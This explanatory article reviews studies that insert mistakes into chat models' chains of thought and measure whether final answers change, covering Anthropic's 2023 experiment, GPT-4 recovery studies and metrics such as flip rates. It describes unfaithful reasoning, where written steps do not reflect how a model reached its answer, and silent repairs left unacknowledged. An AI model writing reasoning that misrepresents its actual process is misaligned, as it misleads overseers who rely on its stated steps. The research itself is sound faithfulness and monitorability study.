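# Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning: How Small Edits to Intermediate Steps Change a Chat Model's Answer

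## What the tests measure: written reasoning, edited steps and changed answers

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write a series of intermediate steps before answering a question that takes some working out. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought. A chain-of-thought perturbation test examines how much the final answer depends on them. An experimenter alters one step, sometimes by only a digit, and checks whether the answer changes. The result matters to anyone who wants to read a chain of thought as an account of how the model got its answer, and to anyone who has to rely on a model when its steps contain a mistake.

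### How an altered step reaches the answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. The model takes all the text so far as its input, the user's question included, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the lengthened text. What the model wrote a moment ago is therefore input to everything that follows, just as the question is. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, put this in a formula. Let x be the question, z the chain of thought and y the answer. A model that answers at once draws from P(y | x). A model that first writes a chain draws from

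P(y, z | x) = P(z | x) · P(y | x, z).

When the experimenter replaces z with an edited chain z′, the last factor becomes P(y | x, z′), and the answer comes from that distribution.

A single token can change the content of the text that follows. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) gives the example of a question about the current British head of state, where the answer can depend on whether a step gives the year as 2021 or 2024. For most tokens, substituting a likely alternative changes only the wording.

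Written steps also let a model carry out longer sequential computations than it could internally. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass their input up through a fixed stack of layers. A result that emerges near the top can return to the bottom only if the model writes it as a token and reads it on the next pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the chain as a working memory that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to use. A chain used this way may still be unfaithful, meaning that the written steps do not reflect the process that produced the answer. As *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) also points out, the tokens could carry the needed information in a form that misleads a human reader or that no human could read.

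Zhu and colleagues tested on a small scale whether written numbers work like stored values. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters to do long multiplication step by step, then changed one number in the working. When they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4, the model wrote 8493 × 7 = 59471, the answer a person would get by carrying the wrong digit. The correct product is 59451. When they changed a carried digit in 7967 × 1, the product stayed the same, apparently because the model had learned to copy the number and skip the working. A model can therefore use an altered step in anything it writes afterwards, but it does not always do so.

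The experiments involve both chat models and reasoning models. A chat model is a language model that, after basic training on text, has been trained to follow instructions and converse. It will write a chain of thought if the prompt asks for one, classically with "Let's think step by step". A reasoning model has been trained further to write long chains and check them, usually by reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers or by imitating the output of another reasoning model. Korbak and colleagues point out that training shapes the two kinds of chain differently. A chat model's chain is trained to look helpful, like the rest of its output. A reasoning model is rewarded mainly for its final answer, so training favors steps that lead to a correct one.

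### One edit from start to finish

In *Fragile Thoughts*, a study of thirteen models, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI chat model, the opening lines of a solution to a word problem and had it write the rest. In the problem, Mark has 14 buttons, a friend gives him three times that number, and another friend then takes half of everything he has. Three times 14 is 42, 42 plus 14 is 56, and half of 56 is 28. Given the correct opening, the model reached 28. When they changed one number so that the opening ended with 42 + 14 = 54, the model wrote that half of 54 is 27 and gave 27 as its answer.

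The arithmetic the model added is correct, and its mistake comes entirely from the 54. This is error propagation, in which the model builds on the wrong step and reaches a wrong answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) distinguishes this from two other outcomes. In a silent bypass, the model reaches the right answer without using or mentioning the wrong step. Here it might write "Sam takes half of the 56, which leaves 28." In self-correction, the model points out the wrong step and repairs it, for example by writing "42 + 14 is 56, not 54, so Mark keeps 28." Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this on another problem in Aravindan and Kejriwal's study, where it called the false figure a typo and went on to the correct total.

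An edited step can contain an arithmetic error, as in 42 + 14 = 54, or it can misstate a fact from the question. In the example Jia and Mu use to illustrate their outcomes, a shopper has 5 apples and buys 3 more, but the edited step has her buying 7, for a total of 12. The addition is correct, so the error can be found only by checking the step against the question. A model might well catch one kind of error and miss the other.

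Deciding which outcome has occurred also takes some judgement, because a model that uses 56 without comment may have either bypassed the error or silently corrected it. Jia and Mu had a second language model label the continuations, and tried four versions of its instructions. Among the continuations in which the error had not propagated, the share labelled as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the version. But two human annotators who labelled 500 continuations agreed every time on whether the error had propagated. Rates of error propagation are therefore much more trustworthy than any split between bypass and self-correction.

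### Unfinished chains, finished chains and reworded questions

GPT-4o-mini's 27 came from a continuation test, in which the experimenter cuts the chain after the edited step and the model writes the remaining steps and the answer. In a completed-chain test, the model receives the whole chain, including the edited step, and gives only the final answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) describes the completed-chain test as a function that takes a question and a chain of steps and returns an answer. The experimenter corrupts some of the steps and compares the answers.

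Suppose an experimenter edits a finished solution to the buttons problem, changing only the sum from 56 to 54. The chain now has 42 + 14 = 54, followed by half of 56 is 28. It contradicts itself but still ends with the correct number. If the model answers 28, it may have recomputed the sum, or it may have copied the 28, particularly if the chain closes with a line such as "The answer is 28". In a continuation test, there is no later text to copy from.

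Jia and Mu prefer continuation for a related reason: a separate request for the final answer lets the model solve the problem again from the question. Continuation makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it, because the question is still in the input. Gemini 3 Flash recalculated every amount in the problem while correcting its typo during a continuation.

Both designs leave the question unchanged, whereas many other studies reword it. If the question is edited so that Mark starts with 16 buttons instead of 14, the right answer changes from 28 to 32, but if only the written working is edited, the right answer is still 28 and the model still has the information it needs to find it. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, compared the two kinds of edit on four small chat models and found that edits to the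 question generally changed more answers. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on a set of school science questions, strong edits to the question changed 84% of answers and strong edits to a step changed 29%. Le and colleagues conclude that models can be compared fairly only on the same kind of edit. Their conclusion could have gone further, because a strong edit to the question can change the correct answer, and the model is then right to change its own.

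### Counting the changes

The commonest measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the final answer changes after the edit. Studies differ on whether they count every change from the original answer or only changes away from a correct one. The robustness ratio compares accuracies instead:

robustness ratio = accuracy with the edit ÷ accuracy without the edit.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right with unedited chains. After the edit, 18 of those 90 answers become wrong, 3 of the 10 wrong answers become right, and 2 more change from one wrong answer to another. In total, 23 answers change, a flip rate of 23%. Counting only the answers that were originally correct, the flip rate is 18 out of 90, or 20%. Accuracy falls from 90% to 75%, so the robustness ratio is 75 ÷ 90, or about 0.83. For GPT-4o-mini and arithmetic edits like the one to the buttons problem, Aravindan and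 Kejriwal report accuracies of 98% and 73%, which gives a ratio of 0.745.

The two measures can give very different results. If, out of 100 answers, ten right ones turn wrong and ten wrong ones turn right, the ratio is exactly 1 even though a fifth of the answers have flipped. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) reports a milder case with edited logic questions, where accuracy hardly moved but individual answers still flipped. Neither measure detects an edit's effect unless the answer changes. If an edit lowers a model's probability for the correct option from 0.95 to 0.85, the model will usually still give the same answer.

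### What would have happened anyway

Interpreting a flip rate requires knowing how often the answer changes without an edit. The software normally picks tokens with some randomness, so the same opening can lead to different endings. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut chains of thought three quarters of the way through and had the model rewrite the rest, leaving the opening unchanged. When the original answer was correct, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, reached it again 95.5% of the time on a set of competition mathematics problems, but only 66.0% of the time on a set of olympiad-level science problems. These figures cover only problems that the model got sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so they overstate the instability on an ordinary set. If an experimenter edited steps in those science chains and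 40% of correct answers changed, about 34 of those 40 percentage points would be due to chance.

Some experimenters, including Garcia, remove the randomness by always taking the most likely token. Running the model again then produces the same text, so the useful comparison is with a harmless edit. In the buttons problem, such an edit might change "Mark had 42 + 14 = 56 buttons" to "that made 42 + 14 = 56 buttons in all". *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this comparison can matter, though with edits to prompts rather than to reasoning steps. Changing the patient's gender in medical exam questions flipped 14.9% of a model's answers, but paraphrasing a sentence flipped 14.1%, so the first figure alone is weak evidence of bias.

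Le and colleagues build this comparison into their measure. They grade each edit from 0 (a paraphrase or a change irrelevant to the reasoning) to 3 (a change that clearly supports a different answer option), then subtract the flip rate for grade 0 edits from the flip rate for grade 3 edits. When they graded the single-step edits from an earlier study, more than half scored 0 or 1. A low flip rate on such edits mostly reflects the weakness of the edits.

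The other control is to ask the question with no chain. If a model can solve the buttons problem without one, an unchanged 28 after the edit doesn't show whether it uses chains of thought when it needs them. Garcia argues that any such study can be interpreted only if accuracy with the chain exceeds accuracy from the question alone by a statistically reliable margin. That margin varies widely. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found that a chain raised a chat model's accuracy from 28% to 43% on algebra word problems, while on easy school science the model scored 96% either way. However, Garcia's condition seems too strict for answers that do change, which can be informative even when the model doesn't need the chain. If a model gives 28 from the question alone and 27 after the edit, the written step has overridden an answer the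 model could reach without it.

### One changed answer, two verdicts

If the answer still changes from 28 to 27 with both controls in place, whether that is a good result depends on what the researcher was studying. Lanham and colleagues were studying faithfulness. A model writes its reasoning before its answer, but that order does not show that the reasoning produced the answer. If an inserted mistake changes the answer, "the model is likely not ignoring the CoT". Korbak and colleagues make the converse point that a low rate of change could mean the chain is partly for show. By this measure, the change to 27 counts in the model's favour. Aravindan and Kejriwal were studying robustness, and for them the same change is a failure because the model accepted a false sum that it could have checked.

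| Outcome | Answer | For faithfulness | For robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error propagation | 27 | Good: the written step mattered | Bad: the error went unnoticed |
| Silent bypass | 28 | Doubtful: the answer did not need the step | Good: the answer survived |
| Self-correction | 28 | Good: the model responded to the step | Good: the error was repaired |

The entry for silent bypass is only "doubtful" because the tests show whether the written steps affect the answer, not whether the original steps accurately recorded the model's computation. Jia and Mu concede that a model which bypasses an edit may have originally described its reasoning honestly, just as a person who can add 42 and 14 in their head may still write the sum down. Neither verdict shows whether the model understands addition.

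Self-correction is the one outcome that counts as good in both lines of research, but the flip rate does not detect it. A model that corrects the 54 and a model that never used it both answer 28, so a study that records only final answers scores them the same.

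## Adding a mistake to a chat assistant's reasoning: Anthropic's 2023 experiment

The usual form of the continuation test comes from an experiment by Lanham and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They were looking for post-hoc reasoning, which is reasoning a model writes when its answer is already settled. A mistake added to such reasoning should not change the answer.

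The model was a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters. Anthropic had trained it first to predict text and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of reply people prefer. It predates reasoning models, and its scores are no guide to current systems. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) still uses the experiment's procedure, but measures how much the original answer's probability drops instead of counting changed answers.

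### The procedure

Lanham and colleagues used eight sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA cover school science. AQuA has algebra word problems, LogiQA has logic questions from the Chinese civil service examination, and MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible ending to a short text. The assistant wrote 100 chains of thought for each question, choosing tokens with some randomness. The chains averaged four sentences, and each sentence counted as a step.

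A second model, trained to predict text but not trained on human feedback, wrote the mistakes. It received the question, the answer options, one sentence from the chain and three worked examples, with instructions to rewrite the sentence to include at least one mistake. In one example, Marla runs 32 laps an hour and Nick walks 12, so Marla completes 20 more. The mistaken version changes the laps to 30 and 10 and the difference to 15, so both figures from the question are wrong, and so is the subtraction.

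The experimenters replaced the original sentence with the rewritten one, deleted everything after it and had the assistant write the rest. They then added a user message asking for the single most likely answer, and recorded the assistant's probability for each option. The chain nearly always stated an answer by then, so the assistant usually only had to repeat it. Jia and Mu object to separate requests of this kind because the assistant could also have solved the question again.

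The paper's main example is an AQuA problem about an invented people, the Huhulians. In the problem, 30% of all Huhulians own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The question is what percentage of all Huhulians have at least four. In its original chain, the assistant multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2%, which is correct. The second model changed the 24% to 20%. The assistant then calculated 20% of 30% and got 6%. That was not among the options (0.084%, 24%, 4.67%, 7.2% and 15.6%), and the assistant chose 4.67%.

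Lanham and colleagues observe that the assistant often picks the nearest option when its result is missing from the list. They cite this case as an illustration, but the calculated 6% is closer to 7.2% (1.2 points away) than to the chosen 4.67% (1.33 points away). If the assistant had picked the nearest option, it would have returned to 7.2%, and the experimenters would have recorded no change even though the mistake had carried through the whole calculation. Whether a propagated error changes the answer therefore depends partly on which wrong options the question offers.

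### The area-over-the-curve score

The assistant rewrites more of the chain after a mistake in the first sentence than after one in the last, so a single rate of changed answers would depend on where the mistakes fell. Lanham and colleagues instead drew a curve for each task and chain length, plotting how often the final answer matched the original against how much of the chain came before the mistake. Their score is the area between the curve and the line at 100%.

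This example uses invented figures for chains of four sentences. When the mistake comes after 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the chain, the answer stays the same in 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of cases respectively, so it changes in 60%, 50%, 40% and 20%. If straight lines join these points, the answer changes in an average of 55% of cases between the first and second points, 45% between the second and third, and 30% between the third and fourth. The average of those three figures is 43%, which gives a score of 0.43.

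The last step is to combine the different lengths, weighting each by how common it is. If 60% of the chains had four sentences and scored 0.43, and the other 40% had five sentences and scored 0.53, the task as a whole would score

0.6 × 0.43 + 0.4 × 0.53 = 0.47.

Lanham and colleagues describe the weighting but give no formula for the area. The straight-line method comes from a companion paper by Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, which applies it to reasoning chains that were cut short, so the calculation for inserted mistakes may differ a little.

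The score is 0 if no mistake changes an answer and close to 1 if almost every mistake does. AQuA's score was 0.52, meaning that the assistant's answer differed from its original one about half the time, averaged over the positions of the mistake. Most of the original answers were already wrong, since the assistant got only 43% of AQuA questions right with unedited chains. Some of the changes may therefore have been improvements, and the score does not show how many correct answers the mistakes spoiled.

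### Results on the eight tasks

The table gives the scores Lanham and colleagues report for inserted mistakes and for truncation, in which they cut the chain short and asked for the answer immediately.

| Task | Score, mistakes | Score, truncation | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.52 | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | 0.31 | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag | 0.23 | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
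| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.20 | 0.11 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.15 | 0.07 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge | 0.11 | 0.05 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy | 0.07 | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The assistant was about seven times as sensitive to mistakes on algebra as on easy science. Lanham and colleagues suggest that it relied on its chain where it could not do the task without one. AQuA and ARC Easy fit that explanation, but LogiQA fits less well. A chain raised accuracy there by only one percentage point, yet mistakes changed nearly a third of the answers. On HellaSwag, a chain made the assistant less accurate, yet the score for sensitivity to mistakes is still the third highest. Lanham and colleagues conclude that reasoning may be faithful even when it doesn't help. Under the condition Garcia later proposed, the LogiQA score would be uninterpretable because the chain brings no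 clear gain in accuracy.

The scores could also reflect ordinary variation in the model's answers. They fall almost steadily as accuracy rises, and are highest on the two tasks where the assistant got 43% right and lowest on the three school-science sets. A model with no strongly favored answer will often give a different one the next time, whether or not anyone has inserted a mistake.

Every task scored lower on truncation than on inserted mistakes, possibly because cutting a chain only withholds information, whereas a mistake can point to another answer. Truncation also involves no newly written reasoning, so the answer is less likely to change by chance.

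Two further tests changed the chain without adding errors. When Lanham and colleagues replaced it with rows of dots, accuracy rose on none of the tasks, so the extra tokens alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning. They also had a language model reword the chain's opening sentences without seeing the question, then let the assistant continue from there. Accuracy stayed close to its usual level on almost every task, so the exact wording seemed to matter little for this chat model, though reasoning models need their own test. Paraphrasing is also a partial control for the mistake test, because both put another model's sentences into the chain. It is only partial because accuracy can hold steady even when individual answers change.

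### Chance and the quality of the mistakes

The assistant wrote the rest of each chain with random sampling, so some answers could have changed by chance. Lanham and colleagues report no baseline for this with inserted mistakes, whereas Iwase and colleagues obtained one from unedited chains. The closest substitute is an appendix graph about paraphrasing, where dotted lines mark how often two independent chains reach the same answer. That rate is roughly the right comparison for a mistake in the first sentence, because nearly the whole chain is then new. For a later mistake, it would exaggerate the role of chance, because two chains that share most of their text should agree more often than two independent ones.

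An experiment by Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, shows how much chance can matter. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small chat model from Meta, and collected 185 maths problems, some of them from AQuA, that it got wrong at first and right after a hint. When they asked again without the hint, the model solved 59% of them. Its answers to these problems were likely to vary between attempts, but a task with 43% accuracy probably contains many such problems.

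Weak mistakes make the scores too low. Lanham and colleagues judged that their method produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time, so up to a fifth of the edits may not have been proper mistakes. If a fifth of them weren't and left the answer unchanged, the score for genuine mistakes would be 0.52 ÷ 0.8 = 0.65 on AQuA and about 0.09 on ARC Easy. Even a plausible mistake may not affect anything the answer depends on, because the second model saw only one sentence of the chain and wasn't told to pick an important figure. Le and colleagues found this weakness in the single-step edits they graded. Chance has the opposite effect and makes the scores too high. Since neither error was measured, the ranking of the tasks is more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

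The score also doesn't distinguish correcting the mistake from silently bypassing it. If the assistant had restored the 24% and reached 7.2%, the experimenters would have counted that chain as evidence of post-hoc reasoning. All changed answers also count the same. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), an audit of medical chains of thought, criticizes measures of this kind for giving a switch from a harmless condition to an urgent one no more weight than any other switch.

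The companion paper offers some evidence that the test measures more than uncertainty. Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave another Anthropic assistant 1,200 questions and varied the format of its reasoning. With an ordinary chain of thought, inserted mistakes changed 9.6% of its answers. When the assistant broke each question into smaller questions and answered them one by one in the same text, mistakes changed 28.7%. Accuracy was almost the same in both formats, at 86.0% and 85.6%, so it is hard to attribute the threefold difference to greater uncertainty. In a third format, the assistant answered each smaller question separately, without seeing the original question. Mistakes then changed 33.6% of answers, but accuracy fell to 81.8%. A model's sensitivity to mistakes therefore depends partly on the format of its reasoning and can't be summarized in a single figure.

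### Model size and training

Lanham and colleagues also compared assistants of different sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion one's, and on six of them it changed the 13-billion model's answers more often than those of any other size. They suspect that the smaller models could not make good use of reasoning, while the largest often produced the right answer without it. They also tested the models on addition problems, controlling the difficulty by varying how many numbers had to be added. On these problems, reasoning changed fewer answers when the model was larger or the sum was easier.

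The experimenters inserted no mistakes to get this result. To save computing, they compared each model's answer after a chain of thought with its answer when it wrote none. They justified this simpler comparison on the grounds that it predicts the results of the truncation and mistake tests well, including the order of the tasks. But a measure that ranks tasks correctly for one model may not rank models correctly, and we don't know how the 13-billion-parameter assistant would have responded to a false 20%.

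Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the size comparison on three families of open models. In the Llama 2 family, as at Anthropic, a chain changed fewer answers in the largest models. In the Pythia family the turning point came at 1 billion parameters instead of 13 billion, and the smallest models kept their answers for a trivial reason: they favoured certain option letters whatever the question. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this as follows:

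corrected score = share of answers that a chain leaves unchanged ÷ share of answers that keep the same letter when the options are shuffled.

A higher score is supposed to indicate less faithful reasoning. A model that always answers A scores 1 ÷ 1 = 1. A model that gets every four-option question right, with or without a chain of thought, picks the same letter only about a quarter of the time after the options are shuffled, so it scores 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4.

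After the correction, differences in accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the scores, compared with 2.5% before. Bentham and colleagues caution against using this kind of comparison to assess faithfulness. Part of the correlation comes from their correction, since the perfect model in the example gets a high score however faithful its chains are. Their warning also applies to the uncorrected scores, because a model that is right both with and without a chain gives the same answer each time. The size result may therefore reflect which models needed a chain more than which wrote faithful ones.

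Training could matter as well as size. Lanham and colleagues caution that models without chat training might change their answers more often after an inserted mistake. Such a model has learned only to continue text plausibly, and the most plausible continuation of a chain that contains the figure 20% uses that figure. Training on human feedback instead rewards the quality of the whole reply. They didn't test this conjecture, although they used a model without chat training to write the mistakes. Researchers later attempted the comparison with base and chat-tuned versions of Google's Gemma, discussed below in connection with easy and hard questions.

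### Checking the measure against known cases

Lanham and colleagues could not check whether a higher score meant more faithful reasoning, because they had no independent way of finding out how the assistant reached its answers. They name this as a key limitation. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, avoided this problem by constructing cases in which they knew whether an explanation was faithful. They made two versions of a model, one that treats the singer Rihanna as a researcher and one that treats her as a lawyer. Both versions should say no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second. A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score, which guessing would do half the time.

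With two small models and four kinds of question, the mistake test identified the matching explanation in 40.5% to 59.9% of pairs, and it did worse than guessing in four of the eight combinations. That version of the test measured the drop in the answer's probability. A version that records only whether the answer changed, as the 2023 experiment did, succeeded in 7% to 15% of pairs on the one model for which Zaman and Srivastava report results. These low figures probably reflect ties, since two explanations with the same verdict count as a failure. The explanations were also short texts written to fit the altered facts, unlike the worked calculation about TVs. Still, if the test cannot reliably identify the faithful explanation in a case this simple, a gap between 0.31 and 0.21 is weak evidence that reasoning is more faithful on one task than on another.

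A related measure, which deletes steps instead of altering them, did even worse. Angdembay and colleagues compared it with human judgements of 633 chains from two small models. Given one faithful and one unfaithful chain, it scored the faithful one higher only about 35% of the time. They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, so the measure treats its faithful chain as unnecessary. The same could happen with inserted mistakes, and the 0.07 on ARC Easy would then be compatible with entirely faithful reasoning. The human judgements are also uncertain, because the annotators could not see inside the models and probably knew which answers were correct.

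In a second paper, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava still recommend tests that damage the chain, but as one tool among several, because different tests often give conflicting results for the same chain. They took chains that a common test classes as unfaithful because they don't mention a hint in the prompt, and replaced each one with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many of their settings, and 60% in one, so chains classed as unfaithful had still affected the answer.

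## Which mistakes GPT-4 repaired, and whether it said so

The score from Anthropic's experiment doesn't distinguish repaired mistakes from ignored ones. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to tell them apart by reading what the model wrote between the mistake and the right answer. Most of their results are for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so they show how one early chat model behaved. The thirteen-model study discussed next has figures for newer models.

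The method comes from an informal experiment by Gao (2023), in *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*. Gao took correct chains from GPT-4, changed a random number by up to three, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. GPT-4 still reached the right answer 68% of the time. It did so 65% of the time on problems it got wrong when it answered without a chain, so the problems were not simply too easy to need one. The base version of GPT-4, without chat training, recovered 63% of the time. This gives little support to Lanham and colleagues' conjecture that base models would follow an inserted mistake more readily, although Gao used only about 100 problems per setting and prompted the two versions differently.

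### Three places for a wrong number

Yee and colleagues used four sets of arithmetic word problems: MultiArith (600 problems), ASDiv (2,096), SVAMP (1,000) and GSM8K (1,319). From each set they drew 300 chains in which GPT-4 had reasoned validly to the right answer. A program raised or lowered a number in the chain by one, two or three and cut the chain immediately after that number, often mid-sentence. GPT-4 then wrote the rest, always taking the most likely token, and a separate request extracted its final answer.

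A copying error changes a number that appeared correctly in the question or earlier in the chain. In one problem, Josie's 10-acre farm produces 5 tons of grapes per acre, and each ton makes 2 barrels of wine. The edited chain gives 7 tons per acre. The model wrote a 5 immediately after the false 7 and reached the correct answer of 100 barrels.

A calculation error changes a result in the step where that result first appears. In one problem, Terry needs 60 yogurts, which cost $5 for four, and the edited chain says that 60 ÷ 4 is 16 instead of 15. The model extended the 16 to 16.5 and answered $82.50, but the right answer was $75.

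In a carried-over error, the wrong result appears a second time. In a problem about three girls' total money, Carmen has $100, Samantha's amount is $25 higher, and Daisy's is $50 above Samantha's. The edited chain gives Samantha $123 and repeats that figure when it turns to Daisy. The model worked out $173 for Daisy, then used the correct $125 for Samantha in the final sum. Its answer was $398 instead of $400, so the study counts this as a failure even though the model corrected Samantha's amount.

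Yee and colleagues expected GPT-4 to recover most often from copying errors, less often from calculation errors, and least often from carried-over errors. After a copying error, the model can copy the right number from the earlier text. After a calculation error, it has to redo the calculation. After a carried-over error, the text supports the wrong number in two places.

Yee and colleagues also checked the edits by hand and discarded any that would not have affected the answer, such as a changed step number. This left between 203 and 295 chains for each combination of problem set and error. Lanham and colleagues did not check their edits this way. Yee and colleagues included no harmless edit for comparison, but GPT-4 recovered from nearly all the copying errors, so cutting and restarting a chain can't have done much harm by itself.

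### Sorting the repairs

Yee and colleagues call a recovery faithful if the model identifies the error, and unfaithful if it reaches the right answer without acknowledging the error. Three science and technology undergraduates labeled the recoveries. They trained together, followed the same written guidelines, divided each batch between them and met weekly to review their labels, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed. The researchers had first tried using a language model to label the recoveries but could not make it accurate enough, and Jia and Mu had the same problem two years later.

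The category of faithful recoveries turns out to be wider than its definition. The annotators used five labels, and three of them count as faithful:

- The model comments on the error, for example with "I'm sorry, that's not correct."
- It redoes the calculation without comment.
- It writes the correct value directly after the wrong one.

Under the last rule, the repair of Josie's harvest counts as faithful even though the model didn't mention a mistake. The two unfaithful labels are for correct values with no visible source and correct values that follow incoherent text. The published figures combine the three faithful labels, so they don't show how often GPT-4 said that something was wrong. Unfaithful recovery corresponds roughly to silent bypass, while faithful recovery includes both self-correction and repairs made without comment.

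"Faithful" also has a weaker meaning here than in Anthropic's experiment. The final version of the paper calls any text faithful if it gives a valid or reasonable argument for its conclusion. A reader can judge that from the text alone, but the model may have reached its answer another way.

Models also repair their own mistakes without comment. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chain that calculates a triangle's longest side as 16, when it should be 13, and then adds 13, not 16, to the other two sides. A reader who used the 16 from the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

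### Recovery by type of mistake

The table shows what GPT-4 did with each type of mistake. The percentages are shares of all edited chains, and the last two columns do not always add up to the recovery rate because of rounding.

| Problem set | Mistake | Chains | Recovered | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | Copying | 295 | 99% | 73% | 27% |
| MultiArith | Calculation | 247 | 78% | 68% | 9% |
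| MultiArith | Carried over | 295 | 33% | 25% | 7% |
| ASDiv | Copying | 274 | 97% | 67% | 31% |
| ASDiv | Calculation | 226 | 74% | 51% | 23% |
| ASDiv | Carried over | 203 | 53% | 16% | 36% |
| SVAMP | Copying | 262 | 98% | 68% | 30% |
| SVAMP | Calculation | 243 | 77% | 55% | 21% |
| SVAMP | Carried over | 235 | 54% | 14% | 41% |
| GSM8K | Copying | 279 | 95% | 58% | 37% |
| GSM8K | Calculation | 224 | 79% | 52% | 27% |
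| GSM8K | Carried over | 242 | 26% | 13% | 14% |

Across the four sets combined, GPT-4 recovered from 97% of copying errors, 77% of calculation errors and 41% of carried-over errors, the order the researchers had predicted. Faithful recoveries followed the same order, at 66%, 57% and 18%, while unfaithful recoveries were 31%, 20% and 23%. GPT-4 therefore left more than half of its recoveries from carried-over errors unexplained.

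The rise at the end comes entirely from ASDiv and SVAMP. Their problems often need only one or two operations, so the second copy of the wrong number may often have been in the chain's last sentence. GPT-4 would then have had almost nothing left to write, and could have solved the problem from scratch when it was separately asked for an answer. If so, the procedure itself produced some of these unfaithful recoveries.

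GPT-3.5, the older OpenAI model, recovered from 65% to 78% of copying errors, depending on the problem set, but from only 10% to 24% of calculation errors and 5% to 15% of carried-over errors. Yee and colleagues report these figures in the first version of their paper, along with the finding that few of GPT-3.5's copying repairs were faithful. A much weaker model than GPT-4 could apparently restore a number that was still in the text, and GPT-4's advantage was mostly in recalculating.

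### Larger errors, garbled letters and a warning

Two further experiments used only calculation errors and added Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. In one, Yee and colleagues raised the same number by either 1 or 101, assuming that a bigger error is easier to notice. In the other, they again changed the number by up to 3, but gave the models reason to expect mistakes, either by garbling ten characters in the text before the wrong number or by replacing the usual "Let's think step by step" with "Let's think step by step, being careful to notice and fix any mistakes."

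The table gives the recovery rate over all four problem sets, with the rate of faithful recovery in brackets.

| Model | Error of 1 | Error of 101 | Error of up to 3 | With garbled letters | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76% (56%) | 97% (87%) | 77% (57%) | 87% (72%) | 82% (64%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 64% (3%) | 89% (2%) | 68% (3%) | 99% (1%) | 75% (15%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 49% (4%) | 89% (16%) | 60% (4%) | 68% (3%) | 58% (8%) |

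All three models recovered more often from large errors than from small ones. The first version of the paper found the same pattern when it tested GPT-4 on carried-over errors, where the wrong number is repeated. On SVAMP, GPT-4 recovered from 40% of these errors when the number was off by 1 and 91% when it was off by 101.

The garbled letters helped every model more than the explicit warning did, which is odd if both were meant to make the model expect mistakes. But the warning raised the share of faithful recoveries in all three models, even in Llama 3, where it did not improve the overall recovery rate.

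### One mechanism or two

Yee and colleagues conclude that language models reason in two distinct ways. Sometimes the model writes an argument that a person can follow, and sometimes it reaches its conclusion through internal processes that the text doesn't capture. They base this conclusion on dissociation, a method from psychology. If a change in conditions affects one behaviour but not another, or affects the two in opposite directions, they may depend on different processes. Psychologists used this reasoning to separate memory for events from memory for facts.

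Yee and colleagues write that factors that made faithful recoveries more common made unfaithful ones rarer, and vice versa. But when Llama 3 was given larger errors, both kinds increased, faithful recoveries from 4% to 16% and unfaithful ones from 44% to 73%. In the abstract of the first version, they also claimed that unfaithful recoveries were more frequent where errors were harder to repair. For carried-over errors, that is true on ASDiv and SVAMP but not on MultiArith or GSM8K, and in the final abstract they say only that the effects diverge.

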